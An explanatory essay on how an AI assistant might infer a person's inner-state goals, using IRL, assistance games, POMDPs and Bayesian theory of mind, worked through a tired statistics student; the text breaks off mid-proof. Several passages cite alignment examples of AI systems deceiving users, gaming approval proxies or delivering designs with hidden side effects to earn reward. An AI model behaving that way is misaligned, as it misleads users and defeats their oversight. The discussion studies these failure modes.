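# Inferring Goals About a Person's Inner States

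## Goals about inner states and the evidence they leave

An inner-state goal is one whose achievement depends at least partly on the person's own mental or physical state. Examples include understanding why a method works, satisfying a curiosity, staying fresh for the next day, and having a good time. Nobody else can observe these states directly, so a teacher, friend or software assistant trying to help has to rely on what the person does and says. Economists and psychologists have long made inferences from such evidence. Researchers who build AI assistants now need to make them too, because an assistant can complete a task exactly as instructed and still not give the user what she wanted.

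A student starts a statistics exercise late one evening with an AI assistant. Twelve people took a reaction-time test before and after a month of longer sleep, and she has to find out whether their times changed. She compared the two columns as if they came from separate groups and found no effect. Because the same people appear in both columns, she should calculate each person's change and test whether the average change differs from zero. That test shows a clear effect. She wants to understand why the pairing matters, and she is curious how the same twenty-four numbers can give a clear result under one test and nothing under the other. She has a lecture at nine and does not want to be worn out. She would also like to enjoy the hour, or at least not hate it.

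Anyone can check whether the exercise is finished by looking for the right figure in the box, and a ten-line program could do the same. That check doesn't settle whether she understands. Her understanding does leave a behavioral trace, meaning a difference that an inner state makes to what a person observably does, but the trace is thin, because copying the solution and working it out can produce the same page. The difference may show only next week, when she meets a new problem whose pairing is a little harder to spot, or tonight, if she asks a question that a copier would not have thought to ask.

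### Three roles of an inner state

An inner state can be a goal, change the weight of other goals, or distort the behavior that would otherwise express them. Understanding is one of the student's goals. As she gets more tired, she wants to go to bed more and to do the exercise less, although she values statistics no less than she did at nine o'clock. Tiredness also makes her misread a column heading or click the wrong button, and these slips are failures to act on what she wants, not changes in what she wants. A single state can play several of these roles at once, and tiredness plays all three here because she also wants to avoid getting tired this evening.

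At 10:50 p.m., after three failed attempts at a problem, a student asks the assistant for the answer. She may think that comparing a worked solution with her own attempt will teach her more than a fourth try. She may have had enough and want to go to bed. Or she may have meant to ask for a hint and clicked the button for the full solution by mistake. The request looks the same in each case, but the right reply depends on her goal. If she wants to study the solution, the assistant should mark the step where hers went wrong. If she is exhausted, a short answer and an easy way to return to the problem tomorrow would serve her better. If she misclicked, it would be kindest not to show her the solution.

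### From choices to wants

Formal work on this problem usually starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation a number representing how much the person wants it. Researchers working on aligning AI with human wishes commonly assume that such a function models human preferences well, though *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists many critics who doubt this. Reward functions are attractive because they yield predictions about behavior that an observer can compare with what people do.

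Nobody picks the best option every time, so the predictions have to allow for error. The usual device is noisily rational choice: the person chooses better options more often, without choosing them always. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a person "noisily expert". In symbols, if R(a) is the reward she expects from option a, the probability that she takes it is

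$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}}$$

where the sum runs over all her options. This is the softmax formula, also known as the Boltzmann model. The number β measures how reliably she acts on her wants. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she settles on the best option nearly every time.

This example applies the formula to the student's request, using invented numbers. While she is rested, trying again is worth 2 to her, a hint 1 and the full answer 0, with β = 1. The cases that follow change one thing at a time.

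| | Tries again | Asks for a hint | Asks for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| The answer is now worth 1.24 to her | 54% | 20% | 25% |
| Same wants as when rested, but β drops to 0.25 | 42% | 33% | 25% |

The chance of the request rises from 9 to about 25 percent whether her wants change or she becomes more careless. An observer who sees only the request should raise the odds of either explanation, relative to the rested student, by a factor of about 2.8, and has no reason to prefer one over the other. Her other choices would help a little to tell them apart, since a careless student asks for hints more often (33 percent against 20). But in the middle row, the answer may be worth more to her either because she wants to study it or because it would let her go to bed. The formula uses only an option's total value, so it gives the same percentages in both cases.

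Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the formula backward, from observed actions to the reward function that would explain them. In Bayesian IRL, the observer starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under that function, and rescales the results to sum to one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many reward functions will generally fit the same behavior, even for a person who never errs. Economists have an older term, revealed preference, for a preference inferred from choices. The student's revealed preference is only that at ten to eleven she preferred having the answer to not having it.

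She could also give a self-report, which is a statement about her own state, wants or experience. "I'm too tired for this" would be enough to tell apart the two students in the middle row, if she knows her own state and describes it honestly.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx points out that people care about far more than their actions can demonstrate, so a system that learns from behavior has to predict most of a person's values from a small sample. He proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behavior, on the ground that a person's values are rationally connected. If the assistant knows that the student plans to run her own experiment next term, it has a better reason to believe that she wants to understand paired data than tonight's clicks could provide. Curiosity seems harder to infer this way. The student wants to know why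 the two tests disagree, and she may want this only for its own sake.

### Wanting to understand and wanting to feel that one understands

Even a perfect record of the student's choices would not settle exactly what she values. She may be convinced that she understands the paired test when she has only followed a fluent explanation of it. *The Pointers Problem* (John Wentworth, 2020) argues that human values in general involve a gap of this sort. It models a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world, made up of variables X, who chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)]. The utility function u does the same job here as a reward function. Most of the variables are latent, so the person has to infer them from the ones she observes. For example, she infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches her eyes.

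People care about those inferred things. Wentworth wants other people to be happy, including people he will never meet, and smiling faces would not satisfy him if the smiles were grimaces. Utility therefore depends on the true values of latent variables, even though the person can only estimate them. A helper that optimizes for the person's estimates goes wrong in a predictable direction. In Wentworth's illustration, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures show mass graves, and the AI concludes that killings should stay out of the news.

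The helper still faces the pointers problem, which is to work out which things in the world, or in the helper's own model of the world, correspond to the variables in the person's head. Sometimes nothing does. For example, someone may care about the happiness of ghosts.

In the student's model of herself, "I understand the paired test" is such a latent variable, and her feeling of understanding is her estimate of it. Introspection gives her some access to the variable, but according to Wentworth, people have only partial and unreliable access to their own models. She wants to understand the test, not just feel that she does. A confident explanation that leaves out the awkward step can raise her estimate without improving her understanding, and if the assistant then asks whether it made sense, her yes reflects the estimate. This worry applies more to some of her goals than to others. She can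 easily be wrong about whether she understands, and somewhat wrong about how tired she is. It is much less clear that she could mistakenly believe she was enjoying the hour, at least while it lasts.

One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that people value the real state for itself, and argued that they ask for reality because they expect illusions to break. On this view, someone who wants a friend to be truly happy wants to avoid finding out later that the friend had been miserable all along, and the student wants real understanding because the exam will expose the fake kind. Wentworth's later review of the post includes a case that is hard to explain this way. People pay to have their names etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system, and someone removes the plaque just before launch. The buyers may never learn of it, yet they cared that their names were really there.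 The case is imaginary and appeals to intuition, so a determined skeptic can reject it. Both views direct the assistant toward real understanding for the student, who has an exam coming, but they would differ about knowledge that nobody will ever test.

Her choices cannot settle which view is true of her. Write X_O for everything she will observe and X_A for her actions, and define a new utility function that averages the latent variables out:

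$$u'(X_O, X_A) = E[\,u(X) \mid X_O, X_A\,]$$

A person who maximizes u′ cares only about signs and actions, but she behaves exactly like one who maximizes u, because averaging in two steps gives the same result as averaging in one. As long as her beliefs about what the signs indicate stay fixed, she makes the same clicks whether she wants to understand or wants the signs that she takes to indicate understanding.

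Understanding may not be a single thing. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses depression as an example. People talk about it as one hidden condition, while many psychologists see it as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Demski imagines an AI that models all the symptoms in detail but has no variable for "depression". He suggests that its estimates should track the truth about depression as people conceive of it, so that they could come to trust those estimates above their own, as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist. The AI should neither resort to persuading people that their depression is gone nor limit itself to their cruder picture. Agreement between its estimate and the person's would be the wrong target, because the AI could achieve it by deceiving her. Understanding a paired test also seems to combine several skills: stating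 the rule, applying it, explaining it, and noticing when it fails. An assistant could track each skill separately, but its overall verdict would still have to fit what she means by "understanding".

Another commenter asked why this would be a problem for a highly capable system, since it would know very well what people mean and a plain English sentence would therefore pick out the right variable. The reply was that a system can know what someone means without acting on it. For example, a system might be trained with a reward for each press of a button, and a person might promise to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The system could understand the request perfectly and still provide a design with side effects that she will notice only after pressing the button. Language models have since made the commenter look right that capable systems would know what people mean.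 A current model will produce a sensible list if asked what it takes to understand a paired test. The reply still holds, because a model that can produce that list may behave as it does because it was trained on users' approval at the end of a session. That approval is a proxy, a measurable stand-in, and it tracks users' feeling of having understood.

### Helpers that do not know the goal

An assistance game is a formal model of a helper who shares a person's goal without knowing what it is. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to "hidden-goal" problems (Fern and colleagues, 2014) and cooperative IRL (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016). The 2016 paper starts from two faults in simply watching people, inferring their reward function and acting on it. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning and infers a desire for coffee would then seek coffee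 for itself, which nobody wants. Second, the method assumes that the person is going efficiently about her own business, but people who know that a learner is watching will often teach instead.

In cooperative IRL, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot's belief about θ is a probability distribution that it updates as the human acts. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acts only for herself, she makes two staples. A robot that began with every value of θ equally likely, and that assumes she acts only for herself, infers that θ is below one half. Its average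 guess is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have concluded that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She would have gained about 4 by giving up 0.02 on her own two items. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best way to perform a task in isolation need not be the best way to perform it in front of a learner. The student does something similar when she types out her faulty reasoning in full, which brings her no closer to the answer but shows the assistant where she is stuck.

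For years researchers solved such games only in toy settings, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of the building game Minecraft in which the goal is a house, specified block by block in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, with more than 10^400 possibilities. Only the human sees the plan. Each placed or broken block earns +1 if it brings the structure closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict both the plan and the human's next move, then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. Participants who built a house with the resulting assistant rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. The AssistanceZero assistant could also infer a lot from little evidence. When it had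 built the walls one block too high and the human broke a single block, it removed the rest of the top row.

The same experiments give some reason for caution about assuming noisily rational choice. After three minutes, a simulated builder whose training approximates the softmax model had completed 79 percent of a house, while real people had completed 25 percent. It also predicted people's individual moves far worse than a model that only imitated them. The best assistants came from training with a simulated builder that combined imitation with planning. Since the softmax model fits people poorly even when they are stacking blocks in full view, it could also be wrong about a tired student.

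All these goals concern paperclips, staples or blocks that both players can see and count, and the only thing hidden from the robot is how much the human values them. This visibility matters for the main promise of assistance games, which is to remove the incentive to deceive. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that they do this because the assistant's reward depends on the true goal and not on the user's approval. In Minecraft a program can compute that reward by comparing two grids, but no program can compare the student's understanding with a plan of it. For language models, they sketch a version in which a second model judges, at the end of a chat, whether the assistant has completed the user's task. Such a judge could tell whether the explanation of pairing was correct and complete, but would have to guess whether the student had understood it.

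More recent work has extended to conversation without changing this. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the outside world plus the conversation so far, and represents the user's intent as a sentence in ordinary language. The goal reward comes at the end and depends on the final state and the intent. An intent such as "she wants to understand the paired test" would fit the notation, but its reward would have to be based on the transcript. The closest thing to tiredness in the model is a cost for reading questions, writing answers and putting up with wrong actions. The user can set that cost and the assistant knows it from the start, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it.

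"She understands" or "she is tired" can be added to the state of the world mathematically, but under the definition of cooperative IRL, both players observe the state, the hidden parameter θ stays constant, and the human knows θ exactly. The student's understanding grows over the hour and her energy runs down. The assistant sees neither, and she has only an imperfect view of them herself. An assistant for her would need a belief about her changing condition as well as her goals, which requires a model with hidden states.

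## Set up the inference with hidden states and goals

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. For example, a robot with poor sensors may not be able to tell which room it is in, so it assigns a probability to each possible room and updates the probabilities as it bumps into things. For an assistant, the hidden part of the situation includes the inner states of the person it is helping.

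| Part | Meaning | For the student's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State s = (w, x, θ) | Everything that affects what happens next | The world w: the page, the data, the clock. Her inner state x: how tired she is, what she understands and believes. Her goal θ: how much she wants to understand, finish or rest |
| Actions a | What the assistant can do | Give a hint, explain, ask a question, wait |
| Transitions T | The probability of each next state, given the state and the action | An explanation may improve her understanding, and ten more minutes may tire her |
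| Observations O | The probability of each observation, given the new state and the action | What she types and clicks, and how long she takes |
| Reward R | The value of each state and action | How good the situation is by her standards θ, minus the cost of interrupting her |
| Discount γ | A number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count | Close to 1, since tomorrow's lecture matters too |

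"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. The hour the student has already worked affects what happens next through her tiredness, so a model that leaves out tiredness can't account for it.

The assistant can read w off the screen but not x or θ, so it keeps a belief b that gives each possible state a probability. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

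$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s. Multiplying it by T gives the probability of being in s and then moving to the new state s′, and the sum adds these probabilities over every s. O then weights s′ by how likely the observation would be if s′ were the true state. The denominator is the total probability of the observation, which makes the new belief sum to one.

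The student's choices enter the calculation through O. A choice model such as the softmax formula gives the probability that she asks for the answer, given her tiredness and her goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is therefore one factor in this larger calculation.

Suppose that at 10:40 the assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 to the student being tired. Over ten minutes, a fresh student becomes tired with probability 0.2 and a tired one stays tired, so by 10:50 the probability that she is tired is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. She then asks for the answer. As in the earlier example, a fresh student does this 9 percent of the time, and a student who values the answer more, here because she is tired, does it 25 percent of the time. The probability that she is tired is now (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.09) = 0.150 / 0.186 ≈ 0.81. If she had tried again instead, which a tired student does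 54 percent of the time and a fresh one 67 percent, the probability would have fallen only from 0.60 to 0.55.

### The student's uncertainty and the assistant's

The student is also uncertain about a hidden state, the reason the two tests disagree. She might think there is a 70 percent chance that she mistyped a number and a 30 percent chance that the pairing explains it. She acts on that belief, whatever the real reason is. The assistant doesn't know what she believes, so it has to estimate that too, which gives it a probability distribution over probability distributions. For example, it might assign 60 percent to her being nearly sure of a typing error and 40 percent to her having no idea.

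An observer who merges these two layers will misread her. If she spends ten minutes rechecking her typing, someone who knows that the pairing is the problem may conclude that she doesn't care about statistics, when she may care a great deal and be looking for the problem in the wrong place.

The learner is also uncertain about her own understanding, because her sense of it can be wrong. She stops practicing when she thinks she understands, so an assistant has to track her understanding and her opinion of it as separate variables. A model could add more layers, such as her beliefs about the assistant, but modelers usually stop at two.

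### Wanting to know, written as a reward

An ordinary POMDP reward depends on the state of the world and the action. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) points out that such a reward cannot express the aim of reducing uncertainty. Suppose two explanations of the disagreement are equally likely and the student would be equally happy for either to be true. A reward on states gives each the same value, say 1, so her expected reward is 1 whether or not she knows which one is true.

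Their remedy is a reward ρ(b) that depends on the belief itself. A natural choice is negative entropy, where entropy H measures how spread out a belief is:

$$\rho(b) = -H(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,\log_2 b(s)$$

With two explanations, a 50–50 belief earns −1, a 90–10 belief earns −0.47 and certainty earns 0. This reward is convex, meaning its average over several beliefs is never below its value at the average belief. Information can therefore be valuable before anyone knows what it will show. If the student starts at 50–50, a test that will move her to 90–10 in one direction or the other raises her expected reward by 0.53, although she cannot predict the direction. Araya and colleagues prove that when ρ is convex, the best total reward obtainable from each belief is also a convex function of the belief. Planners can then approximate ρ with linear pieces and use standard POMDP algorithms with small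 changes.

For an assistant, the belief that goes into ρ should be the student's. If the assistant maximized the negative entropy of its own belief, it would be satisfying its own curiosity, like the robot that learned to want coffee for itself. The student's belief is part of x, the state hidden from the assistant, so "She wants to know" is an ordinary state reward that depends on a state the assistant cannot see.

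Negative entropy also rewards the student for being sure whether or not she is right, and she wants to be right. A student who is 90 percent sure of the wrong explanation earns the same −0.47 as one who is 90 percent sure of the right one. If the reward is instead log₂ of the probability she gives to the true explanation, the first student earns −3.3 and the second earns −0.15. She cannot tell these two rewards apart herself, because averaging log₂ b(s) over her own belief gives exactly −H(b). The assistant can tell them apart when it knows why the tests disagree, and it should use the reward that depends on the true explanation.

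### Inferring goals and beliefs together

People infer what others want and think from their actions. Bayesian theory of mind is a family of models that treats this inference as inverting a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The observer imagines someone who has a goal and a belief and acts roughly sensibly on both, then works out which combinations of goal and belief would have produced the behavior.

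*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) tests such a model on a puzzle in which a player collects keys from closed boxes, unlocks doors of matching colors and reaches one of four gems. Unlike the observer, the player knows what is in the boxes. The program lists every combination of goal and box contents and updates the probability of each after every move, as Bayesian IRL does for reward functions.

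Goals and beliefs have to be inferred together because each helps to interpret the other. When the player picks up a red key needed only for the circular gem, her goal becomes clear. If she still needs a blue key and walks past box 1, she evidently does not believe that box 1 holds one. The program's inferences correlated at 0.93 with the goal judgments of 100 participants and at 0.92 with their ratings of statements about the player's beliefs. For a version that assumed players walk toward their gem and ignore keys, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.04.

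A player who always knows the truth is a poor model of a student, who may be ignorant or mistaken. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) allows for both in its model, LaBToM, which represents a player's belief as three tokens distributed over the possible situations. If a key may be in any of three boxes, there are ten such beliefs, ranging from certainty (all three tokens on one box) to no idea (one token on each). With four possible goals and three possible locations for the key, the observer has to weigh 120 combinations of goal, location and belief. A language model translates English sentences into formulas about probabilities, in which "might" requires the player to give a possibility at least 20 percent and "believes" at least 75 percent. An assistant could check a sentence such as "she thinks the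 pairing might matter" against its estimate of the student's beliefs in the same way.

About 200 people rated such sentences while watching the player, and LaBToM's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.76. The correlation fell to 0.10 when the researchers made the model assume that the player's beliefs were always true, and to 0.40 without planning. The best result from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, was 0.52. These figures measure agreement with onlookers, because the researchers designed the player's moves themselves and there was no real mind to check the people or the model against.

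### Learning a person's mistaken model of the world

The student compared the two columns as separate groups because she misunderstood how such data work, and her steps made sense given that misunderstanding. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) base a method on this observation in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They watch people perform tasks with known goals and search for the rules of the world under which the people's actions would have been nearly optimal.

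Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft down between two flags, and crashed often. The program found that their play would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly than it does. For each button press, it then worked out where the craft would have gone in the slower game and fired whichever thrusters would take it there in the real one. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25, and that they enjoyed playing from 3.92 to 5.92.

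If we ignore a person's mistaken beliefs about what their actions do, we can infer the wrong goal. In a simulated grid whose user confused the buttons, standard inverse reinforcement learning treated her wrong turns as evidence of what she wanted and learned the wrong rewards. When the program estimated her confusion first, it learned accurate rewards.

The method needs to observe a person pursuing varied goals, because many mistaken models can explain the same behavior. If someone only ever heads for one target, an observer can explain anything she does by supposing that she thinks every button leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used nine landing sites, and in some simulations they also assumed that the person's model resembles reality. They mention earlier work by Rafferty and colleagues that inferred students' misconceptions in educational games and used them to personalize hints.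 A tutor could do the same by setting several exercises with a stated aim and looking for the misconception that best explains the errors. However, the method assumes that the person's model is fixed, which fits teaching badly because a tutor is trying to change it.

Inverse rational control estimates a person's goals and her assumptions about the world together. The observer picks trial values for both, solves the POMDP that the person would face with those values, and checks how well the solution predicts her actions. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) applied this to a simulated animal moving between two boxes where food appeared and disappeared, with colors as an unreliable cue to the food. The animal misjudged how often food came and went, and it assigned its own penalties to traveling and pressing a button. Their algorithm alternated between estimating the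 animal's moment-to-moment beliefs and adjusting the trial values to fit.

After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the true values. The estimated effort of pressing the button was too high, which offset errors in the estimated beliefs about food. When Wu and colleagues built a second simulated animal from the estimates, it behaved almost exactly like the first. Similarly, if the student rarely asks for explanations, she may expect little from them or find asking tiresome. How well a record of choices can distinguish such explanations is a separate question.

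In that experiment the observer could see everything the animal saw. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) tested a case where the observer sees the agent's path but not its sensations. Their simulated agent steers toward a firefly that has stopped glowing, judging its position from a noisy sense of its own motion. The algorithm samples sensations the agent might have had and averages over them. With 500 trials of roughly 5 to 15 time steps each, its estimates were close to the agent's true parameters. This is closer to the situation of a tutor, who knows which explanation was on the screen but not which parts the student took in.

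### Tracking trust, workload and memory

An assistant also needs to track inner states that change while it works. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) uses a POMDP to model two of them, trust and workload, each as either low or high. Participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen, with advice from a robot that was right 70 percent of the time. A search took three seconds in light armor, plus another 20 if gunmen were there, and seven seconds in heavy armor either way. The system observed whether people followed the advice and how quickly they decided. It could vary how much the robot showed them, from only a recommendation to a set of thermal images.

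Using data from 196 people, the researchers estimated that a person with high trust follows the advice 97.9 percent of the time and a person with low trust rejects it 99.7 percent of the time. Decisions take about 0.7 seconds on average under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload. Both behaviors are strong evidence of the hidden states. The model starts with an 87 percent probability that trust is high, and a single rejection lowers it to 13 percent if we ignore transitions between states. A response time of three seconds is about 30 times as likely under high workload as under low.

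Part of this strength comes from how Akash and colleagues defined the states. They fitted the model only to compliance and response time, so "high trust" is in effect whatever condition makes people comply. When the robot recommended heavy armor, the fitted probability of moving to or staying in high trust was above 91 percent. The researchers interpret this as caution, since wrongly accepting heavy armor wastes only four seconds. Someone may take the armor as a precaution without trusting the robot at all.

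In two further experiments with 197 people in total, the system used its running estimates to adjust the robot's displays. The quality and speed of people's decisions both fell between the results of always showing the least and always showing the most. The designers could choose where in that range the results fell by changing a setting in the reward. The reward counted seconds lost to bad decisions and to slow ones. Workload affected it only by slowing people down, and whether they minded being overloaded had no effect.

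Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a user who reasons well from a faulty memory. The user looks at an object at one end of a maze, then has to walk to the arm that displays the same object. At each step, she forgets each stored sighting of the object with a fixed probability, called the forgetting rate. Because she can lose old evidence, she cannot update her belief one step at a time and instead recomputes it from whatever she still remembers. Her strategies are sensible given her memory, but they look odd from outside. At a forgetting rate of 0.4 the simulated user stays to look several times, at 0.7 she walks back to check, and at 1.0 she guesses without looking.

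The assistant sees her moves and has to infer her forgetting rate and what she remembers now. It uses a nested particle filter, which keeps a set of candidate rates and, for each rate, a set of simulated memories. After every move, it simulates what she would have remembered under each candidate, computes how likely the move was, and gives more weight to the candidates that made the move more likely. The error in the estimated rate fell by 90 percent within 45 steps. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the estimate moved back and forth for some time between 0.4 and 0.6, which produce similar behavior.

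Zhu and colleagues then put this belief inside a POMDP for the assistant, which can wait, remind the user of something she saw or, for a larger penalty, tell her which way to go. The assistant learned by trial and error to leave users with forgetting rates up to 0.3 mostly alone, to give many more reminders and directions between 0.4 and 0.8, and to rely more on directions from 0.9 upward, where a reminder would not last. The student's assistant faces a similar choice between reminding her of her own earlier step and giving her the next one. But the users in Zhu and colleagues' study were simulated. They followed the same memory model that the assistant used to interpret them, they always believed reminders, and the assistant knew their goal.

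| | What the observer has | What it infers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues (LaBToM) | Moves, part of the map | Goal and beliefs | Ratings by about 200 onlookers |
| Reddy and colleagues | Moves, the goals of training tasks, the true rules | The rules a person assumes | 12 players, plus simulations |
| Wu and colleagues | Moves and everything the agent sees | Assumed rules, costs, beliefs | Simulated forager |
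| Kwon and colleagues | Moves and the true state of the world | Assumed rules, rewards, beliefs | Simulated navigator |
| Akash and colleagues | Compliance, response time | Trust and workload | 393 people online |
| Zhu and colleagues | Moves, the true state of the world, the goal | Forgetting rate, current memory | Simulated users |

In every row the goal lies outside the person: a gem, a landing site, food, a firefly, seconds saved, the right arm of a maze. Inner states matter in these models because they explain or disturb the pursuit of that goal. The mathematics would allow θ to refer to x, making the goal a condition of the person, but these experiments don't show how well such an inference works. The likely difficulty is that such a goal may produce little observable behavior.

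### How much evidence a weak trace provides

Suppose the student asks a "why" question after 55 percent of hints if she wants to learn and after 45 percent if she only wants to finish. Each question multiplies the odds that she wants to learn by 0.55/0.45 = 1.22, and each hint without a question divides them by the same amount. The total change in the odds depends only on the number of hints followed by a question minus the number without one.

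Starting from even odds, 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The necessary lead is

$$n = \frac{\ln 19}{\ln(0.55/0.45)} = \frac{2.944}{0.2007} \approx 14.7$$

If she does want to learn, each hint raises the lead by one with probability 0.55 and lowers it by one with probability 0.45, an average gain of 0.10. The lead is always a whole number, so it must reach 15 to pass 14.7, which takes 15/0.10 = 150 hints on average. At 30 hints an evening, the assistant needs about five evenings to learn what she wants from these hints.

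If the probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, each question multiplies the odds by 9. The necessary lead is 2.944/2.197 = 1.34 and the average gain is 0.80, so the assistant needs 1.34/0.80, or about two observations. One question takes the belief to 90 percent and a second to almost 99. For weak traces, the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities, so halving the gap to 52.5 against 47.5 percent raises the number from 147 to 588. An assistant that can find or create one telling situation gains more than it would by watching for weeks.

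The 147 hints also assume that her goal stays the same throughout. Suppose instead that it switches with probability 0.05 before each new observation, from learning to finishing or back. A belief b in learning first becomes

$$\tilde b = 0.95\,b + 0.05\,(1-b) = 0.05 + 0.9\,b$$

and a "why" question then raises it to

$$b' = \frac{0.55\,\tilde b}{0.55\,\tilde b + 0.45\,(1-\tilde b)}$$

Even if she asks why after every hint, the belief stops rising when the possible switch lowers it as much as the next question raises it. Setting b′ = b gives 0.09b² − 0.04b − 0.0275 = 0, whose positive solution is b = 0.818. At that value, the possible switch lowers the belief to 0.786 and the next question brings it back to 0.818. Ten questions in a row would raise the belief to 0.88 if her goal were fixed, but only to 0.77 here. However long the assistant watches, its belief can't reach 95 percent, because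 above 0.818 old evidence goes out of date faster than new evidence comes in. If she asked why 90 percent of the time under one goal and 10 percent under the other, the same switching would leave a ceiling of 0.993.

### Choosing the variables and the observation model

Every inner variable multiplies the number of states. Three levels of tiredness, five of understanding and four goals make 60 combinations, and adding three levels of curiosity would make 180. Someone also has to estimate how each variable changes over time and how it affects behavior. It is reasonable to include a variable only if it would change how the assistant helps. If the assistant would do the same thing for a bored student as for a tired one, it can track a single variable for both.

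Leaving out a variable that does affect behavior is riskier, because the model will attribute its effects to the other variables. An assistant with no variable for tiredness will explain late-night requests for answers as a wish to finish, and may still assume that wish the next morning. LaBToM's correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.10 when the researchers changed the model so that the player could not be wrong, which shows how large this effect can be.

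The designer also has to decide which hidden variables can change over time. Zhu and colleagues held the forgetting rate fixed and let the memories vary, which sensibly treats forgetting rate as a trait and memory as a state. Goals are harder to classify. Suppose the student asks why after each of 30 hints and then decides that she only wants to finish. An assistant that assumes a fixed goal is by then 99.8 percent sure that she wants to learn, and it would take 30 hints in a row without a question to bring it back to even odds. An assistant that allows the goal to switch with probability 0.05 per step is never more than 82 percent sure that she wants to learn, but it drops below even odds after six hints without a question. Tiredness should clearly be allowed to change, and models of fatigue supply more realistic transitions than a constant probability.

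Mistakes in the observation model O are the most damaging because more data does not correct them. Suppose a student only wants to finish but politely asks why after 52 percent of hints, while the assistant assumes such students ask after 45 percent. Hints followed by a why question then outnumber the others by an average of 0.04 per hint. After about 367 hints, the assistant is 95 percent sure that she wants to learn, and further watching makes it surer. Overstating the strength of a trace misleads the assistant faster. Suppose it assumes that students ask why after 90 percent of hints if they want to learn and 10 percent if they want to finish, when the true rates are 55 and 45 percent. A student who wants to finish then has a 20 percent chance of asking why after both of the first two hints, which leaves the assistant almost 99 percent sure of the wrong goal.

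Counting one piece of evidence several times has a similar effect. Three "why" questions in one exchange may all come from a single confusing sentence, and a model that treats them as independent triples the weight of that evidence. Akash and colleagues note a related weakness in their own model, which assumes that trust and workload do not affect each other.

This inference requires knowing the 55 and the 45. To measure them, a researcher needs students whose goals are already known, and there are only a few ways to get them. Reddy and colleagues assigned the goal, which works for landing a spacecraft, but nobody can assign a student a sincere wish to understand. Akash and colleagues let the algorithm sort behavior into two hidden conditions and named the conditions afterward, so the names may not fit. A researcher could also ask the students about their goals, but any errors in their answers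 would carry over into the observation model.

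## Check what choices can and cannot reveal

Suppose a researcher got past that difficulty and knew exactly how often the student makes each choice in each situation. A weak trace would no longer matter, but the researcher still couldn't infer some of the student's goals. A goal is identifiable from a kind of data if an observer could in principle recover it with enough of that data, and several inner-state goals are not identifiable from choices. This is often because the student chooses by comparing her options, so anything that adds the same amount to all of them doesn't affect her choice.

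### Different rewards, same choices

The student can finish the exercise tonight and be tired tomorrow, or stop now and be fresh. The table gives two accounts of what she wants, with invented numbers. Tomorrow counts 0.9 times as much as tonight, and she chooses according to the softmax formula with β = 1.

| | She doesn't mind being tired | She minds it a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing tonight | 1 | 2.8 |
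| Reward for being tired tomorrow | 0 | −2 |
| Advantage of finishing over stopping | 1 | 2.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 1 |
| Chance that she finishes | 73% | 73% |
| Chance that she finishes if it no longer tires her | 73% | 94% |

Under both accounts, she finishes 73 percent of the time on evenings like this one, so an observer could watch a thousand such evenings without learning whether she minds being tired.

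The example is a case of reward shaping, which changes a reward function without changing the choices it leads to. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof, following the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002). When choices have consequences, the softmax formula applies to Q(s, a), the reward for action a in state s plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow:

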